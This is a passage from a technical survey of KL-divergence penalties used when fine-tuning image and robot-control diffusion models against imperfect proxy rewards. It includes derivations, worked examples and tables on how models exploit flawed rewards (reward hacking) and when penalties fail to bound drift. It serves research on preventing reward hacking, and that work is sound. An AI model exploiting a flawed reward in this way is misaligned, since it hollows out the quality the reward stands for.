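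KL between the two tilts ≤ 2ε/β,  total variation ≤ ½(e^{2ε/β} − 1)

The paper calls this exponential amplification of errors. But total variation cannot exceed 1, so the second bound is uninformative once ε is more than about 0.55β. The exact worst-case total variation is tanh(ε/(2β)), which occurs when the error is +ε on one set of images and −ε on the rest (own derivation). An error of β can therefore misplace up to 46% of the probability, and an error of 4β up to 96%.

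The result depends on the ratio ε/β, which is large at DPOK's β. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.004 in ImageReward is enough to produce the 96%. ImageReward disagrees with human raters on about a third of image pairs for complex prompts, so its errors are presumably far larger. Assuming a maximum error is also optimistic, because training pushes the generator towards images unlike those the reward model was trained on.

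In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens without such a maximum. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error takes extreme values under the pretrained model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

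If the reward is heavy-tailed, there are provably models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL from the pretrained model. This is possible because producing a rare output a small fraction α of the time adds only about α log(α/q) nats of KL, where q is the pretrained model's probability of that output. If the true utility is light-tailed, these models are no better than the pretrained one in the limit as the KL goes to zero.

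Suppose that the probability of a reward above t is 1/t² under the pretrained model, and that fine-tuning raises it to 1/t (own example). This adds at least 1 to the average reward. It requires a KL of 0.036 nats at t = 100, and only 0.0008 nats at t = 10,000. With an exponential tail, where the pretrained probability is e^{−t}, raising the probability to 1/t requires 0.94 nats at t = 100, and the required KL approaches 1 nat as t grows.

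A theorem of this kind shows that bad models exist within a small KL, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL, arguing that once the reward is large, a model at the cap gains more by making its exploits more extreme and letting ordinary quality fall than by making the exploits less frequent.

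Their theorem for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. Lowering β raises the average utility without bound if the error is also independent of the true utility and the utility has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. In an image model, for instance, a saturated colour could raise the score while lowering the quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable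 that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

So heavy tails are a possible problem that these two models did not clearly show. Many image rewards have a fixed range, which rules out heavy tails. The spelling score used by He and colleagues, for example, runs from 0 to 1. Their models hacked it anyway, since hacking only requires a proxy that scores the wrong images higher, and those scores need not be extreme.

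### Image experiments with and without a KL penalty

He and colleagues used two proxy rewards. One uses text recognition (OCR) to measure spelling, and the other, GenEval, uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. They then generated four images for each of 200 other prompts and scored them with automatic quality models that the training did not optimise for.

The base algorithm was Flow-GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a group of images from the same prompt from each image's reward, and normally divides the result by the group's standard deviation. He et al. found that omitting this division reduced hacking somewhat, because dividing magnifies tiny differences in reward between similar images. Their penalised runs omitted it, so the table compares them with unpenalised runs that did the same. Diversity is the average feature distance between images for one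 prompt.

| Proxy and run | Proxy reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, β = 0 | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, β = 0 | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
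| GenEval, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without the penalty, the proxy rewards rose and all the quality scores in the table fell below those of the pretrained model. With β = 0.01, the quality scores were above the pretrained level, and diversity stayed close to it. This is much better evidence for a KL penalty than DPOK's single prompt. However, the runs were compared after equal numbers of steps (600 for OCR and 2,000 for GenEval), when the penalised models had made less progress on the proxy. An unpenalised model might have had some of the same advantage if its training had stopped earlier.

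Results with DiffusionNFT, a different training algorithm, help with this question. All runs used GenEval as the proxy:

| Run | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| β = 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

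After 1,200 steps, the penalised model had nearly caught up with the unpenalised one on the proxy (0.90 against 0.94), but its HPSv3 score was still much higher (10.04 against 5.66). The penalty therefore did more than slow training. However, diversity had already fallen by more than a third by step 400. All three quality scores then fell between steps 400 and 1,200, so the fixed penalty weight β did not keep the model at a fixed distance from its starting point.

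The OCR runs also suggest that the path penalty reduced the reward far more than a marginal penalty would have. If the pretrained model spells the requested text perfectly in just 1% of its images, a model that makes only those images has a marginal KL of 4.6 nats. At β = 0.01, this subtracts 0.046 from the reward, while the OCR score rises from 0.58 to 1. An exact marginal penalty would therefore have allowed an almost perfect score, but the penalised model reached 0.86 (own arithmetic, assuming the printed β is correct). Either the training was far from finished, or most of the path KL came from changes that were not needed to produce such images.

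GARDO, the alternative that He and colleagues propose, applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch, those whose proxy reward looks least trustworthy. It finds them by comparing each image's rank in the batch under the proxy with its rank under two other reward models. It also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 gradient steps and gives extra weight to good images that differ from others in their group.

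On both tasks, GARDO matched the unpenalised runs on the proxy reward and avoided most of the damage to quality. It also did better on the counting test, with 38% accuracy for ten objects. But GARDO uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to flag untrustworthy images, and both are also among the supposedly unseen scores. On HPSv3, which GARDO does not use, its GenEval model scored 9.27, below both the pretrained model and the model trained with the ordinary penalty.

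Replacing the reference also gives up the original guarantee, because each penalty then measures only the drift since the last replacement and nothing caps the total drift from the pretrained model. As one would expect, the HPSv3 score fell slightly in a longer OCR run of 1,400 steps, from 9.75 to 9.51, as the proxy rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

Jena and colleagues are more critical of KL penalties. They first prove that without a penalty, the optimum for each prompt is the single image with the highest reward. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking and conclude that flaws in the reward are not the cause. By the definition used here, though, collapsing onto one excellent image is a loss of variety, which counts as hacking only if people want variety.

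They then trained two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, on two reward models with eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. Their first complaint is that finding a good weight takes a lot of compute. Each run took 32 GPU-hours, so testing eight weights on all four combinations of generator and reward model took about 1,000 GPU-hours. The best weight also differed between generators. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL produced its best images at a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

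That breakdown is surprising because a very strong KL penalty should leave the pretrained model unchanged. The cause was probably unstable training or the form of the penalty, which was an unweighted squared difference between noise predictions, with gradients through only the last step. The experiment is therefore good reason for caution when reusing one model's penalty weight on another, but it is weak evidence about path KL itself.

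Jena and colleagues also object that the penalty ties the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one even where people prefer a different style, and that it applies to every denoising step. They would rather constrain the early steps, to preserve variety, and leave the later ones free to improve the details. A true path KL does nearly the opposite, because it penalizes a given change in velocity more heavily near the image end. Which approach is better depends on the exploit, since leaving the late steps free would do nothing to prevent a hack based on texture.

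Their own method uses no penalty during training. When generating an image, it follows the pretrained model in the early steps and gradually switches to the fine-tuned one. In their tests it gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than any of the KL weights. In a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also preferred it for variety and quality, but that study compared it with a model trained without any regularisation.

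### A fixed budget for path KL

A penalty weight sets how strongly drift is penalized without fixing how much occurs. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* fixes the amount by estimating path KL during training, raising the penalty weight when the estimate is above a chosen budget and lowering it when the estimate is below. Because the sampler is memoryless, the budget applies equally to path KL and marginal KL at the exact optimum.

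The experiments use simulated robot control, not images. The pretrained model generates actions by denoising, and the proxy reward comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict how well an action will turn out. Task success represents true quality. It is easy to measure, unlike image quality, so the experiments are a cleaner test of whether a KL limit protects against an unreliable reward.

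After a million training steps on recorded data, the average success rates over 50 tasks, with eight runs each, were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adaptive path KL budget | 68% |
| DSRL (keeps the pretrained model fixed and learns which starting noise to use) | 46% |
| QAM-E (a variant of QAM) | 45% |
| QAM (Adjoint Matching with a fixed penalty weight) | 35% |

The headline comparison, 68% against 46%, is with DSRL, which is a different kind of method. QAM is the more informative baseline because it differs from the adaptive version mainly in keeping its penalty weight fixed. On a separate task, moving a can with a robot arm, QAM's training loss grew beyond 10²⁰ and its success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero, while the adaptive version stayed stable.

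The paper also varied the budget from 0.5 to 4 nats on four tasks, and tight budgets worked best on all of them. Budgets this small do limit exploits. By the event calculation, a type of action whose pretrained probability is one in a million can make up at most 5% of the output at 0.5 nats and 34% at 4 nats. However, larger budgets gave better results on a set of puzzle tasks with many more possible states, so the best budget depends on the task.

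The weight's place in the training also mattered. In the main method, the weight shrinks the change in velocity that the network learns. In an alternative version, the network learns the full change, and the trainer adds a separate KL penalty to the loss. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the main method stayed close to the budget, while the alternative went well above it and succeeded less often. The paper concludes that a strong critic can override a separate penalty.

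Scale may explain part of the difference. For a fixed set of trajectories, the main method divides the ideal change in velocity by λ, and the separate penalty divides it by 1 + λh/2, where λ is the weight and h is the length of a sampling step (own derivation). With ten steps, the separate penalty needs a weight of 180 to match a weight of 10 in the main method. A weight that adapts slowly could take a long time to reach that value.

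A KL budget is attractive for image models because it replaces a weight that has no obvious meaning with a number of nats. But an image latent has thousands of coordinates, and if fine-tuning moves all of them slightly, a budget of 4 nats could stop the training before the images have visibly changed. A budget large enough to allow these small shifts would also allow the exploits listed in the table.

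## When the implemented penalty is no longer an upper bound

A budget of 4 nats limits exploits only if the number that the trainer monitors is at least as large as marginal KL. Many methods penalise something that resembles path KL but lacks this guarantee. The proof of the bound needs five conditions:

- Each step's squared difference in means has the weight 1/(2σ_t²), or a larger one.
- The noisy images x_t come from the fine-tuned model's own runs.
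- The sum covers all T steps.
- Both models draw x_T from the same distribution.
- Users generate images with the same sampler whose steps the sum describes.

The gradient term that DPOK drops is not on the list because dropping it affects training but not the value of the sum. A method that breaks one of the conditions may still report a number above marginal KL, since path KL can be much larger, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

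### Changing the weights of the steps

Rescaling can undo some changes to the penalty. The Flow-GRPO objective, as Xu and colleagues write it, averages the KL over the steps, so multiplying by the number of steps recovers the sum. More generally, if every step has at least a fraction c of its exact weight, the reported number is at least c times path KL. That number can be too small to bound marginal KL, but dividing it by c gives a valid upper bound again (own derivation).

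Two denoising steps are enough to show this (own construction). Let x_2 be standard normal, and let each pretrained step multiply the current value by 0.6 and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.8, so that x_1 and x_0 are standard normal too. The reward is x_0 itself, and β = 1. At the optimum, fine-tuning adds a constant at each step, and the constant is larger where the penalty is weaker:

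| Weight on first and last step, relative to exact | Shift of the images | Reported penalty | True path KL | Marginal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ½ and 1 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1 and ½ | 1.51 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 1.14 |

The reported penalty is larger than marginal KL when the weights are exact, but smaller when either weight is halved. Halving the last step's weight causes the larger error, because a change at that step reaches the image in full, while the last step shrinks any earlier change to 60% of its size.

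A common simplification for flow models gives the squared velocity difference a weight of 1 at every t, instead of the exact weight, which is (1 − t)/t at η = 1. The uniform weight is too small near the image end. At the start of the last step, the exact weight is 9 with 10 equal steps and 39 with 40, so a trainer would have to multiply the uniform penalty by 9 or 39, respectively, to be sure of an upper bound (own arithmetic).

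Avoiding the exact weights can make training more stable. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with a low-variance estimate of the reward gradient. Training became unstable and eventually failed with the weights that follow from the path-space derivation. With weights that stay bounded as t approaches 0, the model learned much faster than with the original objective. The experiments measured how quickly and stably the reward rose, but did not compare any penalty with marginal KL. The squared term they re-weighted measures distance from the model that generated the batch, not from the pretrained model.

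### Leaving out steps or changing the start

In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune image-to-video models to keep a person's face recognisable. The reward is a similarity score from a face-recognition network. To save memory, they backpropagate its gradient through only the last four of eight denoising steps, and they sum the penalty over the same four steps. Their formula equates this partial sum with the KL between whole trajectories, using step weights that they do not specify.

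Even with exact weights, the chain rule gives only

marginal KL ≤ KL at x_K + Σ_{t=1}^{K} E[ KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t)) ]

where "KL at x_K" is the drift that the two models have already built up when the last K steps begin. It is zero if the earlier steps are unchanged. That may hold for the largest model that Shen and colleagues train, which has a separate expert network for low noise levels. They train only this expert, so nothing is missing if it runs only in the last four steps. Their own 15-billion-parameter model is dense, so training it on late steps presumably alters the early ones too. In the two-step example, if fine-tuning adds 1 at the first step and nothing at the last, marginal KL is 0.18 nats and a penalty on the last step alone is zero.

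Shen and colleagues show that during training the KL stays low and stable with the penalty, and rises quickly and erratically without it. This is weak evidence about the videos, since penalizing the KL would be expected to keep it low. The measurements of the videos themselves are more informative. Face similarity rose by 20% to 46% across three models, while general video-quality scores held up. But these results compare the fine-tuned models with the models before fine-tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

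The per-step sum can omit even more when the starting noise changes. For DSRL, the robot-control method that learns only which starting noise to use, the sum is exactly zero no matter how much the actions change. Adding the KL of the starting noise, as in Tang's objective, restores the bound.

### Discounted steps and stored trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward or penalty n decisions later by γⁿ. The sampler makes its first decision at t = T, so the KL at step t is multiplied by γ^{T−t}, and the steps closest to the final image get the least weight. For example, with 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the last step gets 0.6% of its undiscounted weight. A discounted sum can therefore be far below marginal KL.

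The penalty can still be strong enough, because the reward has a discount too. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, state the objective, in the notation used here, as

E[ γ^{T−1} r(x_0) − β Σ_t γ^{T−t} KL_t(x_t) ]

Dividing the objective by γ^{T−1} leaves the optimum unchanged and gives the KL at step t the weight γ^{−(t−1)}. The weight is 1 at the last step and larger at every earlier one, up to about 175 in the example. Relative to the reward, the objective therefore penalises drift at least as strongly as undiscounted path KL does (own rearrangement). Dividing the discounted sum by γ^{T−1} also makes it a valid upper bound, which it is not on its own.

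Kang and colleagues' training loss keeps these relative weights. It leaves the KL undiscounted and multiplies the predicted reward by γ^{t−1}. However, it breaks the second condition because it takes its noisy images from a replay buffer, a store of earlier runs that lets training reuse rare, diverse and high-reward samples.

Suppose the pretrained model draws layout B in 1% of its runs, and a buffer from early in training contains B at the same rate (own example). The fine-tuned model now draws B in half of its runs, which adds 1.61 nats to the penalty. When it draws B, its last step also differs from the pretrained model's by 4 nats. A penalty computed on the buffer includes that difference in only 1% of cases, for a total of 1.65 nats. Computed on the model's own runs, the total is 3.61 nats, and marginal KL is also 3.61 if the finished image reveals the layout. The error is largest for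 the kinds of image the model has only recently begun to make, which are also where a new exploit would appear.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also discounts a KL term. Its method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-reward trajectories and training the model to imitate them. The discounted KL measures how far the searched trajectories are from the current model, so it does not directly measure total drift from the pretrained model. A variant called DAV-KL adds an undiscounted penalty for departing from the pretrained model, evaluated on the searched trajectories.

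Lee and colleagues compared the variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an aesthetic predictor as the reward. Diversity is a perceptual distance between images:

| Model | Aesthetic score (the reward) | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

The penalty evidently restrained the model, even though it is computed on the wrong trajectories to be an upper bound. It also reduced the gain in reward by more than a third. It would be fairer to compare the penalized model with an earlier checkpoint of DAV that has the same aesthetic score.

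### Velocity anchors on re-noised images

Methods like DiffusionNFT train on finished images with fresh noise mixed in, so they do not store trajectories. This allows fast deterministic samplers and can give less noisy gradients. On four prompts, Xu and colleagues found that the reward-gradient estimate based on the sampler's own random noise had 13.8 times the variance of the estimate used with re-noised images.

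Re-noising alone does not invalidate the bound. Xu and colleagues note that re-noised images have the same distribution as the trajectories of the η = 1 sampler if the network predicts the correct average velocity for the images it makes. If the pretrained velocity is also correct for its own images, the formula derived earlier for exact velocities shows that a velocity anchor with the exact weight (1 − t)/t equals marginal KL. If these conditions don't both hold, a fine-tuned network can make new images through changes at noisy states that re-noising rarely produces, and the anchor then misses much of the drift.

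Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, approximate the KL from the pretrained model by a velocity anchor with weight 1 at every t. A Gaussian example shows how this can go wrong even with exact velocities (own derivation). Let the pretrained images be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let fine-tuning shift them by m. The velocity then changes by m t / [(1 − t)²s² + t²] in size. With the exact weight, the integral is m²/(2s²), which is the marginal KL. With weight 1, it is πm²/(4s). For a shift of one standard deviation, m = s, this gives:

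| Spread s of the pretrained images | Marginal KL | Anchor with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

The anchor is too small whenever s is below 2/π (about 0.64). An image latent has many directions in which the pretrained model's images barely vary, probably including those that encode fine texture. A texture exploit could therefore shift the image distribution by many nats while incurring little penalty.

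Three other choices in Centered Reward Distillation also separate its penalty from marginal KL:

- **The images.** They come from a moving average of the model's recent weights, not from the current model.
- **The scaling.** Zhu and colleagues multiply each image's penalty by its reward, which runs from 0 to 1, so that low-scoring images can change quickly. This can only lower the total.
- **The reference.** They anchor to the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance makes the pretrained model follow prompts better, so it is a sensible target, but an anchor of zero then means that the model imitates the guided version, not p_pre.

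The penalty still seems to help. With GenEval as the reward, Centered Reward Distillation and DiffusionNFT reached similar GenEval scores, 0.93 and 0.92. On ImageReward, which neither used in training, Centered Reward Distillation scored 0.98 and DiffusionNFT scored 0.63. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also have different main losses. In a more direct test within Centered Reward Distillation, increasing the penalty's weight slowed the rise in reward and usually gave better-looking images.

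Zhu and colleagues also report a failure when the reference model in their main loss, a second moving average, followed the current model too quickly. The measured distance from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. A sudden rise in the anchor is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the images have barely changed.

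### Preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. When p_θ is the exponential tilt of p_pre, an image's reward equals β log[p_θ(x_0) / p_pre(x_0)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two images for the same prompt are compared, so the model's log-ratios can replace the rewards. Training then raises the preferred image's log-ratio relative to the other's.

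For a diffusion model, log p_θ(x_0) is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO replaces it with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can be estimated from denoising errors on re-noised images. Zhu and colleagues cite Diffusion-DPO among their sources for this substitution and make it in the main loss of Centered Reward Distillation, which uses groups of scored images instead of pairs.

The difference between two ELBOs is not a bound on anything, though, because each differs from the true log-likelihood by its own amount. For any model p,

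log p(x_0) = ELBO(x_0) + S(x_0),  with S(x_0) = KL( q(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0) ‖ p(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0) )

where q is the standard process that adds noise to an image. S measures how far the model's own histories of that image differ from standard noising. Subtracting the two models and averaging over the fine-tuned model's images gives (own rearrangement)

marginal KL = E[ELBO_θ − ELBO_pre] + E[S_θ] − E[S_pre]

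The ELBO difference is below marginal KL whenever S_θ is larger than S_pre on average. Fine-tuning can cause this by disturbing the noising process. Zhu and colleagues also weight every t equally, so their version is not exactly a difference of ELBOs. They list guarantees under such approximations as an open problem.

A low preference loss also does not bound marginal KL, even with exact likelihoods. The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' log-ratios in each pair, so both log-ratios can fall by 5 nats without changing it. The lost probability must go to other images, which may not be in the training data.

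### Training with noise and generating without it

If a trainer meets the first four conditions with a noisy sampler, the bound covers the images from that sampler. However, users often turn the noise off, and path KL then gives no useful bound because it is infinite for almost any change to a deterministic sampler.

If the fine-tuned and pretrained networks both predict correct velocities for their own images, the noisy and deterministic samplers produce the same images in continuous time, and the bound carries over. Otherwise it can fail. Let the pretrained images be standard normal, let fine-tuning add to the velocity an amount that depends only on t, and start both samplers at t = 1 − 1/40 to avoid the infinite noise at t = 1. Among all such changes that move the deterministic sampler's images by one standard deviation, take the one with the lowest path KL under the η = 1 sampler (own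 derivation):

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Path KL of the noisy sampler | 0.27 nats |
| Marginal KL of the noisy sampler's images | 0.14 nats |
| Marginal KL of the deterministic sampler's images | 0.50 nats |

The change is concentrated near the noise end, where path KL gives velocity differences little weight. Starting the samplers at t = 1 − δ with a smaller δ makes the mismatch worse. The lowest path KL is roughly 1/log(1/δ), which tends to zero as δ shrinks, while the deterministic sampler's image distribution still moves by 0.5 nats. So no fixed safety factor can convert the noisy sampler's bound into one for the deterministic sampler.

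This proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show that reward training produces one. The velocity change in the example is extreme, reaching about 11 at the noise end. Testing what happens in practice would require measuring the drift of both samplers' images after the same training run, which Xu and colleagues do not do. They train with 10 denoising steps and evaluate with 40, so the sampler in the penalty and the one that makes the test images also differ in their number of steps.

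Sampler settings can change the output of a fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on spelling without guidance, then generated images with guidance at a scale of 3. Spelling accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.04. The weights were identical, so any KL computed for the unguided sampler would not have reflected the difference.

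## Penalties on the generated images themselves

A penalty computed from finished images works with any sampler, but computing marginal KL requires densities that nobody can evaluate. Existing methods replace it with a distance that can be estimated from samples, limit it by choosing which images to train on, or estimate only its gradient.

### Turning a distance between distributions into a reward

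Passaro and colleagues call their method Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR). They object that a velocity anchor penalises changes in the sampling dynamics even when the image distribution is unchanged, as in the example of rotated starting noise. They add that heuristic weights on the steps further weaken the link between the anchor and marginal KL in methods that train on re-noised images.

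DFR aims to maximise

E[r(x_0)] − λ R(p_θ) − β KL(p_θ(x_0) ‖ p_pre(x_0))

where R measures some undesirable change in the image distribution and λ is its weight. R is one number for the whole distribution, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each image. The first variation of R provides one. Suppose that training shifts the distribution slightly from p to p + εη, where η adds as much probability in some places as it removes in others. The first variation δR/δp is the function for which

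R(p + εη) ≈ R(p) + ε ∫ (δR/δp)(x) η(x) dx

It tells us how quickly R rises as probability moves onto image x. The gradient with respect to the network's weights is then

∇_θ R(p_θ) = E[ (δR/δp)(x_0) ∇_θ log p_θ(x_0) ]

This has the same form as the gradient of the expected reward. A trainer can therefore add −λ δR/δp to each image's reward and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged, without differentiating through R.

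If R were marginal KL, its first variation would be log[p_θ(x) / p_pre(x)] + 1, which again requires the densities. DFR therefore uses measures whose first variation is an average over samples.

The optimum is an exponential tilt with the combined reward in place of r. The added reward depends on the distribution itself, so the tilt has no explicit formula. Passaro and colleagues show that the optimum is unique when R is convex, and training approaches it by recomputing the added reward from the current model's images.

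### The MMD, Fréchet and DreamSim versions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distances between images within and across the two distributions. In DFR, its square is

MMD² = E‖x − y‖^b − ½ E‖x − x′‖^b − ½ E‖y − y′‖^b

where x and x′ are independent images from the fine-tuned model, y and y′ are from the pretrained one, and b is between 0 and 2. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. The added reward for an image x is

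r_MMD(x) = E‖x − x′‖^b − E‖x − y‖^b

The first term pushes the fine-tuned model's images apart, and the second pulls them towards the pretrained model's images. Passaro and colleagues set b = 1.75 and compute the distances on Stable Diffusion 3.5's own latents, so this version needs no other network.

Take the generator that makes photographs and paintings equally often before fine-tuning and photographs 90% of the time afterwards. Let the distance be 1 between a photograph and a painting and 0 between two images of the same kind (own example). A painting then gets an added reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a photograph gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Both added rewards become zero if the shares return to 50%.

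Unlike KL, MMD does not add a large penalty when rare images become common. In this example, MMD² is the square of the change in the share of photographs, so if paintings disappear, MMD² is 0.25 and marginal KL is 0.69 nats. If instead a one-in-a-million type of garbled image, at distance 1 from everything else, comes to make up half the output, and photographs and paintings share the rest equally, MMD² is only about 0.19 but marginal KL is 6.2 nats. MMD also gives little weight to directions in which images barely vary. In one dimension, a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 nats to marginal KL whatever the standard deviation is, but MMD² with b = 1.75 is about 3,000 times smaller when the standard deviation is 0.01 than when it is 1 (own calculation). A subtle texture exploit could therefore incur almost no MMD penalty.

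The Fréchet version compares features that image-recognition networks extract. For a single feature f, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under each model, the distance and the added reward are

FD = (μ_θ − μ_pre)² + (σ_θ − σ_pre)²

r_FD(x) = −2(μ_θ − μ_pre) f(x) − (1 − σ_pre/σ_θ) (f(x) − μ_θ)²

The first part of the reward corrects a shift in the mean. If fine-tuning has narrowed the spread (σ_θ < σ_pre), the second part gives higher rewards to images far from the mean. With many features, covariance matrices replace the standard deviations. Different distributions can have the same means and covariances, so a distance of zero does not guarantee that the distribution of images is unchanged.

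Estimating a covariance matrix takes far more images than one training step supplies for a prompt, so Passaro and colleagues maintain running averages over many prompts. They measure the spread within prompts, because variation between prompts is not the diversity they want to preserve. This choice makes the penalty non-convex, so the proof of a unique optimum no longer applies.

The third version uses DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. DreamSim turns each image into a feature vector z(x) of length 1, and the method adds the reward −z(x) · E[z(x′)], which is higher for images unlike the model's other images for the same prompt. The formula doesn't use images from the pretrained model, so this version is a diversity bonus, like the one in GARDO, and does not measure drift.

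### The algorithm, and why it keeps the velocity anchor

DFR adds one operation to RAM, a 2026 method that trains on re-noised images. Each training step goes as follows:

1. A lagged copy of the model generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts.
2. The trainer scores the images, subtracts the average for each prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in that step.
3. DFR computes its added reward, subtracts the prompt average, multiplies by λ, and adds the result to the normalised score. Call the total A.
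4. The trainer mixes fresh noise ε into each image to get x_t.
5. The network's velocity moves towards the target v_θ + β(v_pre − v_θ) + 100 A (ε − x_0 − v_old), where v_old is the lagged copy's velocity.

An image becomes more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. The β term is the velocity anchor. Because the normalised score is multiplied by 100, these β values are not comparable with DPOK's.

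Like Diffusion-DPO, RAM uses the denoising loss on re-noised images in place of log p_θ(x_0). DFR makes the same approximation, so its penalty is on the images, but the resulting updates are not exact.

Passaro and colleagues keep the anchor to stabilize training and limit drift. They also argue that it is compatible with the added reward, because the ideal optimum still preserves the pretrained noising process. This argument applies to a true KL, but the implemented anchor weights each t by 2t, whereas the exact weight at η = 1 is (1 − t)/t. At t = 0.1, close to the image, the implemented weight is 0.2 and the exact weight is 9. DFR therefore combines a distance that gives no limit in nats with an anchor that isn't an upper bound on marginal KL.

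### Results at equal reward

Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on OCR spelling accuracy, with three random seeds per configuration. They compared models at the first checkpoint that reached a chosen reward, because otherwise a slow method could look safe only because it had learned less.

They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between 64 fine-tuned and 64 pretrained images for each prompt, using features from the Inception-v3 network. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. All fine-tuned models below reached a reward of 0.96 on the task shown:

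| Model | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | OCR: drift | OCR: diversity | OCR: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 | 1.00 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 119.9 | 0.174 | 219.1 | 0.128 | 0.55 |
| RAM, β = 4 | not reached | not reached | 138.0 | 0.185 | 1.06 |
| RAM, β = 5 | – | – | 136.8 | 0.192 | 1.04 |
| DFR, MMD (β = 2; 4 for OCR) | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 | 1.06 |
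| DFR, Fréchet (β = 2; 4 for OCR) | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 | 1.10 |
| DFR, DreamSim (β = 2; 5 for OCR) | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 | 1.01 |

The headline figures of up to 12% less drift and up to 29% more diversity come from different versions on different tasks. The Fréchet version had about 12% less drift than RAM on OCR, and the DreamSim version had 29% more diversity than RAM on GenEval (our arithmetic from the tables). Even the DreamSim version recovered only about 40% of the diversity that RAM had lost on GenEval.

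At a GenEval score of 0.95, raising β achieved much of the same effect. RAM with β = 3 had a drift of 113.2, compared with 111.2 for the MMD version, a difference within the variation between seeds. DFR has a clearer advantage at 0.96, a score that RAM reached on every seed only with β = 2. With β = 4, the GenEval score rose and then declined in every run, so a stronger anchor can destabilise training.

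DFR makes each training step at most about 9% longer, but it also needs more steps. On GenEval, the three versions took 40% to 62% longer than RAM at the same β to reach a score of 0.95. Passaro and colleagues report that the MMD version took 7% longer, but they compare it with RAM at β = 3, which is slower. On OCR, the MMD and Fréchet versions took 35% and 46% longer than RAM at the same β, and the DreamSim version took about 1% longer.

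The ablations are the β sweep and the comparison of the three versions. The DreamSim version reduced drift least and increased diversity most, as expected from a penalty that only pushes images apart. But every run kept the velocity anchor, so the experiments do not show whether a penalty on the images would be enough by itself.

### What the drift and diversity scores measure

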